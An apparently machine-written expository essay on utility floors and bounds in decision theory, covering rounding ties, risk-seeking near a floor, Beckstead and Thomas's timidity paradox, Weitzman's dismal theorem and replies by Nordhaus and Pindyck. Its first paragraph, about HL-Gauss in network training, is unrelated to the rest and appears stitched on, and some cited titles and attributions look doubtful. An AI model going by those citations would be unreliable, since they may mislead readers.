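HL-Gauss helped less in some other tasks. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained programs to solve simulated physics tasks of three sizes. HL-Gauss clearly improved results on the small and medium tasks, but only modestly on the large ones. On the large tasks, limiting the size of the network's internal weights helped much more, and adding HL-Gauss as well did not consistently improve results further.

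### Ties that carry over and ties that do not

Rounding gives some outcomes with different utilities the same code. These ties are transitive, so if a ties with b and b ties with c, then a ties with c. The ties can still look arbitrary. In the three-bit example, outcomes worth −1.36 and −2.90 share a code, while outcomes worth −1.35 and −1.36 don't.

People's indifference often works differently. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose 401 cups run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. He can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between them, but he prefers the first to the last. Luce called this pattern of preferences a *semiorder*. In its simplest form, a person prefers a to b only if a's utility exceeds b's by more than a fixed threshold, the *just-noticeable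 difference*.

Luce's coffee drinker could accept 400 exchanges, none of which seemed to make him worse off, and end up with the cup he likes least. But an agent whose stored expected utilities tie exactly can lose at most one quantisation step by exchanging tied acts, however many exchanges she makes, because the unrounded expected utility of each act is within half a step of the same stored value.

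She can lose this protection if she allows for rounding errors. Rounding can create a difference of up to Δ, so she might treat two acts as tied whenever their stored expected utilities differ by no more than Δ. If Δ is 0.03 and three drugs have stored values of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, she is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the first to the third. Programs that compare floating-point numbers with a tolerance produce the same pattern. She can avoid moving to worse and worse drugs through a series of ties by comparing every drug with the best one available, instead of with the one she accepted last.

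## How does a floor change choices between risky acts?

When a computer rounds utilities, it can give different large losses the same utility. A floor distorts choices among large losses even if the agent stores every utility exactly. If her utility keeps falling as losses grow but never drops below the floor, she must sometimes prefer a gamble to a sure loss equal to the gamble's average loss.

### Why a floor leads to gambling

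A utility function is *concave* over losses if each further unit of loss lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. An agent with such a function never prefers a gamble to a sure loss equal to the gamble's average loss. The function is *convex* if each further unit lowers utility by less than the one before. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) describes convexity as diminishing sensitivity to larger losses and explains why it makes an agent seek risk. By Jensen's inequality, when the function is convex, the average utility of a gamble's outcomes is higher than the utility of their average.

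No utility function can have a floor, keep falling as losses grow and also be concave everywhere. Let u(L) be the utility of losing L, m the floor, and d the drop from u(0) to u(1). If u were concave, every further unit would lower utility by at least d, so

u(n) ≤ u(0) − nd.

For any n above (u(0) − m)/d, the right-hand side is below the floor, which is impossible. So there must be some L at which the next unit of loss lowers utility by less than the last one did:

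u(L) − u(L+1) > u(L+1) − u(L+2).

Rearranging gives ½u(L) + ½u(L+2) > u(L+1), so the agent prefers an even chance of losing L or L+2 to losing L+1 for certain. The proof works from any starting loss, so there are gambles like this however large the losses are. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) uses similar reasoning about the total well-being of a population.

Suppose the agent has the last section's utility function, −(1 − e^(−L)), whose floor is −1. A sure loss of 3 has utility −0.9502 and a 95% chance of losing 100 has expected utility −0.95, so she takes the gamble even though its expected loss is 95. The table gives the sure loss that she finds exactly as bad as each of several chances of losing 100.

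| Chance of losing 100 | Expected loss | Equally bad sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 95 | 2.996 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 6.91 |

The last column would be the same if the possible loss were a million instead of 100. The first row shows that the problem also arises outside desperate situations. To remove a 1% chance of losing 100, she would pay only about a hundredth of the expected loss.

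This function is convex over all losses, but others become convex only after some point. If the utility of losing L is −L²/(L² + 300), the agent avoids risk among losses below 10 and seeks it among losses above 10. For example, she prefers a sure loss of 5 to an even chance of losing 0 or 10, but she prefers an even chance of losing 10 or 30 to a sure loss of 20. Replacing 300 with a larger number raises the loss at which she starts to seek risk, but there is such a point however large the number is.

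A floor also affects how an agent responds to higher stakes. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning k and a 40% chance of losing k, and her utility for a change of x is 1 − e^(−x), where x is negative for a loss. This function has a ceiling but no floor, and she refuses the bet once k exceeds about 0.41. If she values a loss of k at −(1 − e^(−k)), which gives the function a floor, the bet is worth 0.2(1 − e^(−k)), so she accepts it at any stake. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) shows that whether an agent eventually refuses such bets depends on how fast utility falls with large losses compared with how fast it rises with large gains. A floor makes utility level off as losses grow, so any bet with a high enough chance of winning is acceptable at every stake.

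### Floors that an agent can reach

In the first example, the agent's utility never reaches its floor, so she always prefers a smaller loss to a larger one. With a *hard floor*, all losses beyond some point have the same utility. Suppose utility is −L/10 for a loss L of up to 10 and −1 for anything larger. The agent prefers a 70% chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 8, since the gamble is worth −0.7 and the sure loss −0.8. Like the earlier agent who truncated her utilities, she has no reason to reduce a loss of 50 to 20, even if she would give up nothing by doing so.

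An agent with the exponential utility function would prefer a smaller loss, but she wouldn't give up much to get it. The difference in utility between losing 20 and losing 50 is about two billionths, so she would rather lose 50 with a one in 100 million chance of losing nothing than lose 20 for certain. On a computer, rounding gives all sufficiently large losses the same utility, which turns this floor into a hard one.

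Limited liability creates hard floors in finance. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found that people often seek risk when they face losses, which may look irrational. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, argue that a trader who risks enormous losses may be rational, because if the bank fails, she loses only her job and perhaps her reputation.

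Armstrong and Brigo prove that limits on *expected shortfall*, the average result in the worst few per cent of cases, don't restrain such traders. Regulators and banks often use these limits to control risk. Suppose a trader's utility runs from 0 to 1, and she wants to gain 100 in every case except one rare disaster. Her average over the worst 5% of cases must be no lower than −10. The table shows how large a loss the limit allows in the disaster.

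| Chance of disaster | Loss in the disaster | Average of the worst 5% | Most the disaster can lower her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | −10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 5,400 | −10 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 54,900 | −10 | 0.0001 |

The disaster's expected loss rises slightly with each row, from 4.5 to about 5.5, while its effect on the trader's expected utility falls tenfold each time. She pays for her gains by selling others protection against the disaster. Armstrong and Brigo assume that the price of such protection, per unit of probability, grows without bound in the worst states, as it does in the standard Black–Scholes model of option markets. She can then pay for any gain she wants by selling protection against a rare enough disaster. The limit therefore does not change the highest expected utility she can approach.

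They propose that the risk manager instead limit expected losses measured by a second, concave utility function. In reasonable markets this does restrain the trader, even if the second function is only modestly concave. By the proof above, a concave function that keeps falling with losses can't have a floor, so the remedy requires someone other than the trader to use a utility function without one.

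### When the unknown has the lowest value

Some agents give unconsidered outcomes the lowest value on the scale as a precaution. How cautious this makes them depends on their present position. Let the floor be 0 and the ceiling 1. An agent whose present position is worth s is considering an act that has a probability q of an unconsidered outcome with default value d. If the act's known outcomes are worth k on average, she should take it when

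(1 − q)k + qd > s.

In the table, the act's known outcomes are always 0.05 better than her present position.

| Present position | Largest acceptable q if the default is 0 | Largest acceptable q if the default is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 33% | any |
| 0 | any below 100% | any |

With a default of 0, an agent in a good position avoids acts that have even a small chance of an unknown effect. An agent already at the floor cannot end up worse off. For example, a patient who is certain to die without treatment, and who values both death and unknown effects at 0, should take any experimental drug that has some chance of helping. All else equal, she still prefers a drug with a smaller chance q of an unknown effect, because an unknown effect takes the place of a possible cure.

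Raising the default to 0.3 makes the agent in a good position somewhat bolder. It affects an agent whose position is worth less than 0.3 more strongly, because she now has a reason to seek unknown outcomes. If her position is worth 0.1, she would take an act whose known outcomes are worth only 0.05 if the chance of an unknown outcome is above 20%, whereas she would never take it with a default at the floor.

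A floor-valued default also makes an agent explore less as her position improves. At a utility of 0.5 she would accept a 7% chance of an unknown effect for an improvement of 0.05, but at 0.9 she would refuse it. A hard floor that is too high creates the opposite danger, because the agent is likely to believe wrongly that things can't get worse and may stop being careful. If someone places losing her job at the floor, she will see no reason for caution after she is dismissed, although she could still lose her health.

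### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Removing the floor also causes problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

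Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- A *timid* theory sometimes lets a tiny decrease in the probability of a payoff outweigh any finite increase in its size.
- A *reckless* theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff to any finite payoff for certain.
- An *intransitive* theory sometimes ranks A above B and B above C, but doesn't rank A above C.

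The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff will always make up for a slightly lower probability. A finite number of such exchanges can reduce the probability from one to any positive number. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

In expected utility theory, timidity is equivalent to a ceiling on the utility of finite payoffs, and *negative timidity*, the corresponding attitude to bad outcomes, is equivalent to a floor. For example, an agent facing years of suffering instead of happiness might assign L years a utility of −(1 − e^(−L)). Each exchange she is offered multiplies the suffering by ten and makes it 0.1% less likely. She refuses to exchange a certain year for a 99.9% chance of 10 years. But if she starts with 10 years, she accepts the next exchange and every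 later one. She also prefers a 63% chance of 10⁴⁵⁹ years of suffering to one year for certain.

If her utility instead falls by the same amount for every year, she refuses every exchange. By transitivity, she must then choose a year of suffering for certain over less than one chance in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Beckstead and Thomas call this *negative recklessness*.

### What the floor costs

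Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity especially implausible because it leads to extreme risk-seeking among very bad outcomes. They also show that every timid theory faces a version of the Egyptology objection, which concerns events the agent can't affect. For losses, the problem is that further harm seems to matter little where things are already bad.

Suppose an agent's utility depends on the total loss, and there is an even chance of a loss of 10 in another galaxy, whatever she does. She must choose between two acts. Act B adds a loss of 10 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and only if the distant loss doesn't happen. Act C adds a loss of 10,000 whenever the distant loss does happen. Act B lowers her expected utility by about 0.0001 and act C by about 0.00002, so she chooses C, even though its added loss is a thousand times larger than B's and five thousand times more likely.

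In Kosonen's example, an agent chooses between two options whose outcomes depend on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first option leads to many unhappy lives and the second to far more. If it lands tails, one person gets a lollipop under the first option and two people do under the second. Near the floor, the additional unhappy lives may lower utility by less than the additional lollipop raises it. With the exponential function and losses of 20 and 1,000 on heads, the agent chooses the second option if the second lollipop adds more than two billionths to utility.

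A floor can also lead an agent to prioritize the wrong case. Suppose that a loss of 20 is 99% likely and a loss of 1 is 1% likely. Halving the larger loss adds 0.00004 to expected utility, while reducing the smaller one to 0.9 adds 0.0004, so the agent prefers to make the unlikely, mild case slightly better. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem near a ceiling, where the inhabitants of a utopia may give priority to helping a few people in the unlikely event that their histories are false.

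Kosonen's main objection concerns *Ex Ante Pareto*, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. She considers an agent who ranks outcomes by total well-being but whose utility function is bounded. Suppose the world contains 20 units of misery, and Alice can either stay as she is or take a coin toss that makes her better off by 1 or worse off by 1.1. If Alice is risk-neutral, the toss is worse for her, and it affects nobody else. But the agent's utility function is convex at this level of misery, so the toss has a higher expected utility than leaving Alice as she is. The agent therefore chooses the toss, which violates Ex Ante Pareto.

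Giving Alice another attitude to risk doesn't solve the problem. Kosonen proves that if social utility has both a floor and a ceiling, it will always conflict with Ex Ante Pareto in some cases. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when the members of a population maximise expected utility, an agent who does the same can satisfy this principle only if her utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Kosonen's agent can't meet this condition because her utility is a nonlinear function of the total.

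### Can the agent defend her floor?

The agent can lower the floor. If L measures millions of years of suffering instead of years, she won't make the exchanges described above until the suffering is a million times greater. But the proof still applies, and she will also give more weight to improbable disasters that involve less suffering than that.

Another defence denies that badness continues to grow at the same rate. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that imagined utopias and dystopias both seem to level off in value as its author tries to make them more extreme. Beckstead and Thomas disagree about dystopias, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. Their view is more persuasive when the suffering belongs to different people, because someone in pain suffers no less when others are also in pain. The difficulty of imagining a worse world may also reflect only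 the limits of imagination.

The agent could accept this and still have a floor if her utilities measure how much outcomes count in risky choices rather than how bad they are. Two unhappy lives could then be twice as bad as one without having twice the effect on her utility. This makes her position consistent, but she has to defend being risk-seeking about badness.

She might instead remove the floor and ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a version called *tail discounting*, which uses the extreme ends of a prospect's range only to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, a slightly smaller chance of any finite catastrophe is no worse than a slightly larger chance of a minor loss. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable. Kosonen shows that ignoring small probabilities also leads to violations of Ex Ante Pareto, so Ex Ante Pareto doesn't favour this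 method over a bound.

The defender can also question whether any acceptable theory lets an agent ignore distant events completely. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes two planets that each face a St. Petersburg gamble. If a dime first lands heads on toss n, each planet gets 2ⁿ happy lives. In the alternative, a penny decides which planet gets one life, and the other gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Each planet's new gamble, considered alone, is worse because it has the same probabilities as before but one life fewer in every outcome. An agent who judged each planet separately would therefore have to call the alternative worse, even though the two planets together get 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives either way. This only partly weakens the objection to bounded utility, because the conflict requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes and the choice between acts B and C does not.

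Unbounded utility creates its own conflicts. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory must either rank some gamble above all its possible outcomes or deny that an act is at least as good as another when its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. Reckless agents are also likely to accept any finite loss for any chance of an infinite payoff. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, a 2024 reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can rationally set formal decision theory aside when huge values lead it to paradox. This may resolve the devil case, but it doesn't help an agent whose floor is close, because the choice between losing 3 and a 95% chance of losing 100 involves no huge values or tiny probabilities.

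Beckstead and Thomas identify another difficulty for an agent who isn't sure that her utility scale should have a floor. Suppose she applies expected utility theory to this uncertainty as well, and always prefers an act that is better according to one theory and no worse according to any other. By Harsanyi's theorem, her utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities in all the theories she takes seriously. If any of those utilities has no floor, the sum generally has none either.

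For example, she might give a weight of 0.99 to −(1 − e^(−L)) and 0.01 to −L. A sure loss of 3 is then worth −0.97 and a 95% chance of losing 100 is worth −1.89, so she no longer takes the gamble. But she is now negatively reckless, which means she will accept any finite sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one. She could avoid this by following only the theory she considers most likely, but she would then ignore the others even when her choice is disastrous by their standards.

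## What does the floor decide when the outcome may be catastrophic?

Climate economists have argued about utility functions without a floor since Weitzman (2009) derived his *dismal theorem* in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem implies that if a society has a commonly used utility function of this kind and can't rule out a collapse of its consumption, there is no limit to what it would give up now for a little guaranteed consumption later.

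### How the willingness to pay loses its limit

Let c be consumption per person after subtracting climate damage, with the present level set at 1. Weitzman starts with the utility function

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

where η, the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, measures how strongly people dislike risks to a given share of their consumption. A plausible value is 2, which gives u(c) = −1/c. Halving consumption again and again lowers utility from −1 to −2, −4, −8 and so on, so there is no floor as c approaches zero. Marginal utility, the value of a small additional amount of consumption, is c^(−η). At 1% of present consumption it is 10,000 times as high as it is today.

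Suppose the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution (a bell curve). If people know the curve's width, extreme collapses in consumption are so improbable that expected marginal utility is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which can't rule out a much wider curve. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a *heavy tail*, in which the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially.

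Expected marginal utility then depends on whether probabilities fall faster than marginal utility rises. Suppose the chance that log consumption drops by at least z shrinks in proportion to z⁻¹⁰. Going from z = 5 to z = 10 makes the drop about 1,000 times less likely but marginal utility about 22,000 times as high, and further doublings of z widen the difference. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the same step makes the drop about 4 × 10¹⁶ times less likely, which easily outweighs the rise in marginal utility.

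With the heavy tail, expected marginal utility is infinite. Apart from discounting, it equals the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. The tail stays heavy after any finite number of observations, and the amount stays infinite at any finite discount rate.

Weitzman estimates a 5% chance of eventual climate warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, over roughly two centuries. He calls these estimates wildly uncertain, and his theorem doesn't depend on them.

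### Putting a price on survival

Weitzman restores a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below a lower limit D, which he relates to the *value of a statistical life*. Economists infer this value from the extra consumption people require for accepting a small risk of death. Someone who requires 1% more consumption for a 1 in 10,000 risk values a life at λ = 100 times annual consumption. In Weitzman's model, this gives

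D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)),

which is 1/(1 + λ) when η is 2. With death at 0, the utility of consumption c is then 1 + λ − 1/c, and present consumption is worth λ.

Suppose a society faces a probability q of a catastrophe that would end it. It would give up a share w of its consumption to remove this risk if

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ,

so w = qλ/(1 + qλ). Weitzman reports the result for q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, and the formula gives the other rows.

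| Value of a life, λ | Lower limit on consumption, D | Share given up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% |

Studies of individuals suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman argues that the figure for a whole civilisation is presumably much higher, but nobody has measured it, and he thinks it can be estimated at best to within a factor of ten. Only the product qλ matters here, so a tenfold error in λ changes the result as much as a tenfold error in q, the probability of catastrophe. Weitzman calls the lower limit ad hoc and defends it only as better than the alternatives.

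### A cut-off in a one per cent chance

In a smaller model, the cut-off affects the answer even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Let utility be −1/(2c²), where c is consumption, which is Weitzman's function with η = 3. Consumption stays at 1 with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 it falls to some level between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The agent treats any consumption below a cut-off e as if it were e.

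The expected utility contributed by the 1% chance is

0.01 × [−∫ 1/(2c²) dc − e/(2e²)] = 0.005 − 0.01/e,

with the integral running from e to 1. The last column of the table gives the share of consumption she would surrender for certain to remove the risk.

| Cut-off e | Utility at the cut-off | Contribution of the 1% chance | Share she would surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | −0.095 | 8% |
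| 0.01 | −5,000 | −0.995 | 42% |
| 0.001 | −500,000 | −9.995 | 78% |
| 0.0001 | −50,000,000 | −99.995 | 93% |

Without a cut-off, the contribution is −∞. Dividing the cut-off by ten makes the contribution about ten times as large. Outcomes below the cut-off account for about half of the contribution in every row, although their total probability is only 1 in 10,000 when e is 0.01 and 1 in 100,000 when e is 0.001. The agent therefore can't justify a particular cut-off by saying that consumption will almost certainly stay above it.

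### How heavy must the tail be?

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem requires special conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He set out those conditions more simply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose the probability that consumption falls below c shrinks in proportion to cᵏ as c approaches zero, so that a smaller k means a heavier tail. Expected utility is then finite only if η is below k + 1. The cut-off model has k = 1 and η = 3, so its expected utility would not be finite without the cut-off.

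Weitzman's theorem holds for any positive η because he assumes that the logarithm of consumption has a heavy tail. As c approaches zero, the chance that consumption falls below c then shrinks more slowly than any positive power of c, as if k were zero. So the two economists disagree partly about which quantity has the heavy tail, and there are few observations of near-total collapse to settle the question.

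Nordhaus looked for evidence in past economic disasters, using changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. He estimated k at 4.22 for all disasters and 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. Taking k as 3, he concluded that the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which seems higher than people's usual aversion to risk.

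That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Nordhaus states the limit for expected *marginal* utility, but because his estimates describe cumulative probabilities, expected marginal utility is finite only if η is below k itself. The limit is therefore 3 if k is 3, and about 2.4 using his estimate of k for the worst declines, not far above Weitzman's value of 2. The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia. A collapsing country can also get help from others, which may not be possible in a global catastrophe.

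Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman averaged the upper 5% limits from 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, when independent studies together should narrow the range. Nordhaus uses ice-core records of past temperatures to put an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that the studies are better regarded as competing models than as repeated measurements of one quantity. He would still be worried if the chance of exceeding the median limit of 6.4°C were 2% instead of 5%.

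A limit on warming doesn't set a limit on harm, because nobody knows how much damage very high temperatures would do. Weitzman compares two formulas for the share of consumption that remains after T degrees of warming, 1/(1 + γT²) and e^(−γT²). With γ at 0.004, a value chosen here for illustration, both leave about 97.5% at 2.5°C. At 20°C, the first leaves 38% and the second 20%. At 30°C, they leave 22% and 3%. Observations of mild warming can't show which formula is right.

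Nordhaus's objection about policy is more fundamental. The theorem contains no policies, and the value of a policy depends on what it can change. For instance, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, how bad they are would not affect which policy we should choose.

The cut-off model illustrates why an infinite marginal value need not justify unlimited spending. Suppose the agent can store consumption and be sure of having it later, even after a collapse. Her utility is −1/(2c²) in each of two equally important periods, with no cut-off. The first tiny amount she stores has infinite marginal value because it prevents consumption from reaching zero. But she does best to store only about 9% of her present consumption, since marginal utility falls quickly once she has some protection. If she had no other protection, she would give up any share of her consumption short of 100% to prevent the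 collapse altogether. Weitzman likewise denies that his result means society should spend everything it has on the climate.

*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) tests the theorem on estimates of the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. The test estimates a *tail index*, which measures how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. If the index is 1 or lower, the average is infinite. Anthoff and Tol found that two of the three climate-economy models they examined don't support the theorem. The third supports it at low discount rates with most estimation methods, and a collection of previously published estimates gives it qualified support.

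The test can only detect heavy tails that the models produce. Weitzman had warned that simulations may stop before they reach the worst cases. He thought modelers should include losses of 99% of consumption, or even more, before discarding the rest of the tail.

### Utility functions that stay finite

An agent can also avoid infinite values by changing her utility function instead of her probabilities. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's original function, which has no lower limit on consumption, implies that they should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Weitzman replies that Nordhaus uses a function of the same form in his climate model, so doubts about that form also make Nordhaus's more moderate recommendations uncertain.

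In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) argues that marginal utility should become very large near zero consumption but not infinite. In his example, warming of T degrees multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + T), so 10°C destroys 91% of it. Nordhaus's climate model predicts a 19% loss at that temperature. Pindyck also compares a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution that both give warming above 4.5°C a probability of about 10%. The probability of warming of 20°C or more is 1.7% under the heavy-tailed distribution and 0.0045% under the thin-tailed one.

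He assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The table applies his formulas with η = 2. Since consumption can't fall below zero, a limit on marginal utility also creates a floor on utility. The second column gives this floor on a scale where present utility is −1.

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Implied floor | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, heavy tail |
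|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | −12 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | −22 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | −32 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | −202 | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| never | none | 13.0 | infinite |

With a floor of −12, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the heavy-tailed one, because it makes moderate warming more likely. The heavy-tailed distribution justifies more when the floor is −32. Pindyck concludes that knowing only whether the tail is heavy gives little guidance for policy. His example equally supports Weitzman's concern about arbitrary limits, since the expected value under the heavy tail keeps rising as the floor falls.

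Pindyck's function has another advantage over a simple cut-off. An agent who treats everything below e as equally bad will gamble near that floor. Pindyck's agent never seeks risk, and she gains from any increase in consumption, however poor she is. Her utility function can be concave and still have a floor because her consumption cannot fall below zero.

Masako Ikefuji and three co-authors proposed a smoother function in 2013, called *Pareto utility*:

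u(c) = 1 − (1 + c/a)^(−h),

where a and h are positive numbers. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so its expected value is finite whatever the probability distribution. Relative risk aversion is (h + 1)c/(c + a), which approaches h + 1 for a rich agent and zero for a very poor one. The agent remains averse to risk at every level of consumption.

With h = 2, a positive affine transformation turns this function into −1/(2(c + a)²), which is the utility function from the cut-off model with a small amount a added to consumption. The 1% chance of collapse then contributes −0.495 if a is 0.01 and −4.995 if a is 0.001. The smoother function removes the infinity, but a tenfold change in a still changes this contribution about tenfold. The agent can't infer the right value of a from ordinary choices, because relative risk aversion at present consumption is nearly the same for both values, at 2.970 and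 2.997 respectively.

In 2013, Antony Millner thought the strongest reply to Weitzman was to criticize the utility function, but that this raised an ethical question economists had neglected. A planner has to combine many people's utilities into a measure of social welfare, and some ways of doing this make a catastrophe infinitely bad even if each person's utility has a floor. For example, if v is a person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, a planner who strongly dislikes inequality might add up −1/v for everyone. This sum falls without limit as anyone's v approaches zero.

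Millner also objected that standard measures of welfare handle changes in population badly. A model with a fixed population represents a catastrophe as everyone surviving on almost nothing, but in a real catastrophe many people might die or never be born. He proposed a measure, based on work in population ethics, that reduces the contribution of catastrophes to welfare. The floor for one person's consumption therefore doesn't determine the floor for society.

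### Giving rare catastrophes separate weight

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky made the opposite complaint in 2000, that expected utility with bounded values neglects rare catastrophes. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and one plan's expected utility is 0.01 higher than another's. By the q(M − m) limit, changing what happens in an event with probability q changes each plan's expected utility by at most q, so it changes the gap between them by at most 2q. If q is below 0.005, the agent keeps the same preference however disastrous that event becomes. Whenever two plans differ in expected utility, there is some probability below which catastrophes can't affect the choice.

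Chichilnisky's axioms rule this out. They require, roughly, that a ranking of uncertain prospects

- be linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes,
- be sensitive to rare events, however small their probability, and
- be sensitive to frequent events, so that the rare ones never decide everything.

Expected utility with bounded values violates the second requirement, and a rule based only on the most extreme states violates the third. Chichilnisky showed that a ranking that meets all three is the sum of an ordinary expected utility and a term that depends only on what happens in events of arbitrarily small probability.

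An agent is choosing between two plans to protect a city from asteroids. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.90, and plan B, which includes deep shelters, has an expected utility of 0.89. As the size of the asteroid increases without limit, its probability approaches zero, and utility approaches 0 under plan A but 0.5 under plan B. If the agent gives expected utility a weight of 0.95 and the limiting utility a weight of 0.05, plan A scores 0.855 and plan B about 0.871, so she chooses B.

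The axioms don't determine the weight of 0.05, so using them replaces the choice of a floor with another choice that evidence can't settle. The second part of the score is also unaffected by how likely large asteroids are. If a new telescope halved the probability of every large impact, without preventing the largest ones, it would improve only the first part. If the agent's list of states is finite and each has a positive probability, no event is arbitrarily rare, so the second part has no effect. It would give no extra weight to an unconsidered drug effect with a probability of 0.05, for example.

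### Precaution when every option may bring surprises

Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend precaution without assigning probabilities to particular disasters. An agent who has often met outcomes she had not thought of can infer that her current list of possible outcomes is incomplete too. If such surprises have usually been bad in some field, she has reason to distrust her expected-utility calculation there and avoid acts that expose her to more of them, even when those acts look best given the outcomes she knows about.

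The argument is most convincing when one of the options is free of surprises. The policy-maker considering reflective particles in the stratosphere may have no such option, because warming can also have unforeseen effects. Ice cores show that carbon dioxide stayed roughly between 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years. By 2009, when Weitzman answered Nordhaus, it had reached 385 parts per million. It had risen by 25 parts per million in ten years, a change that had previously taken more than a thousand years.

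Using invented numbers, suppose the known outcomes are worth 0.80 on average if she injects the particles and 0.75 if she doesn't. Injection has a 5% chance of an unforeseen effect, and any such effect is worth d under either option.

| Chance of a surprise without injection | Lead of injection | When injection is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0.05d | if d is above −0.2 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | always |
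| 10% | 0.085 − 0.05d | if d is below 1.7 |

In the first row, a moderately bad surprise is enough to justify leaving the stratosphere alone. In the last row, the worse she expects surprises to be, the stronger the case for injection. A rule that ranks every act that could lead to bad surprises below every act that couldn't gives no answer in the last two rows, because both options could lead to them.

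She would still need to ask whether surprises would be equally bad under the two options. Injection might disrupt rainfall in some new way, while unchecked warming might release large amounts of methane from the sea floor. If she dislikes unexplained variation, as Walker and Dietz's agent does, she would also compare the range of possible effects under each option.

Whether she could reverse each option also matters, and this doesn't always favour delay. Pindyck points out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions early, but that money spent on cutting them is also hard to recover, which favours waiting.

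Precaution against one catastrophe also uses resources that could protect against others, such as nuclear terrorism or a pandemic. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of its output to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much to avoid all twelve would take 120% of output, so society would have to pay less for at least some of them, however low it sets the floor.
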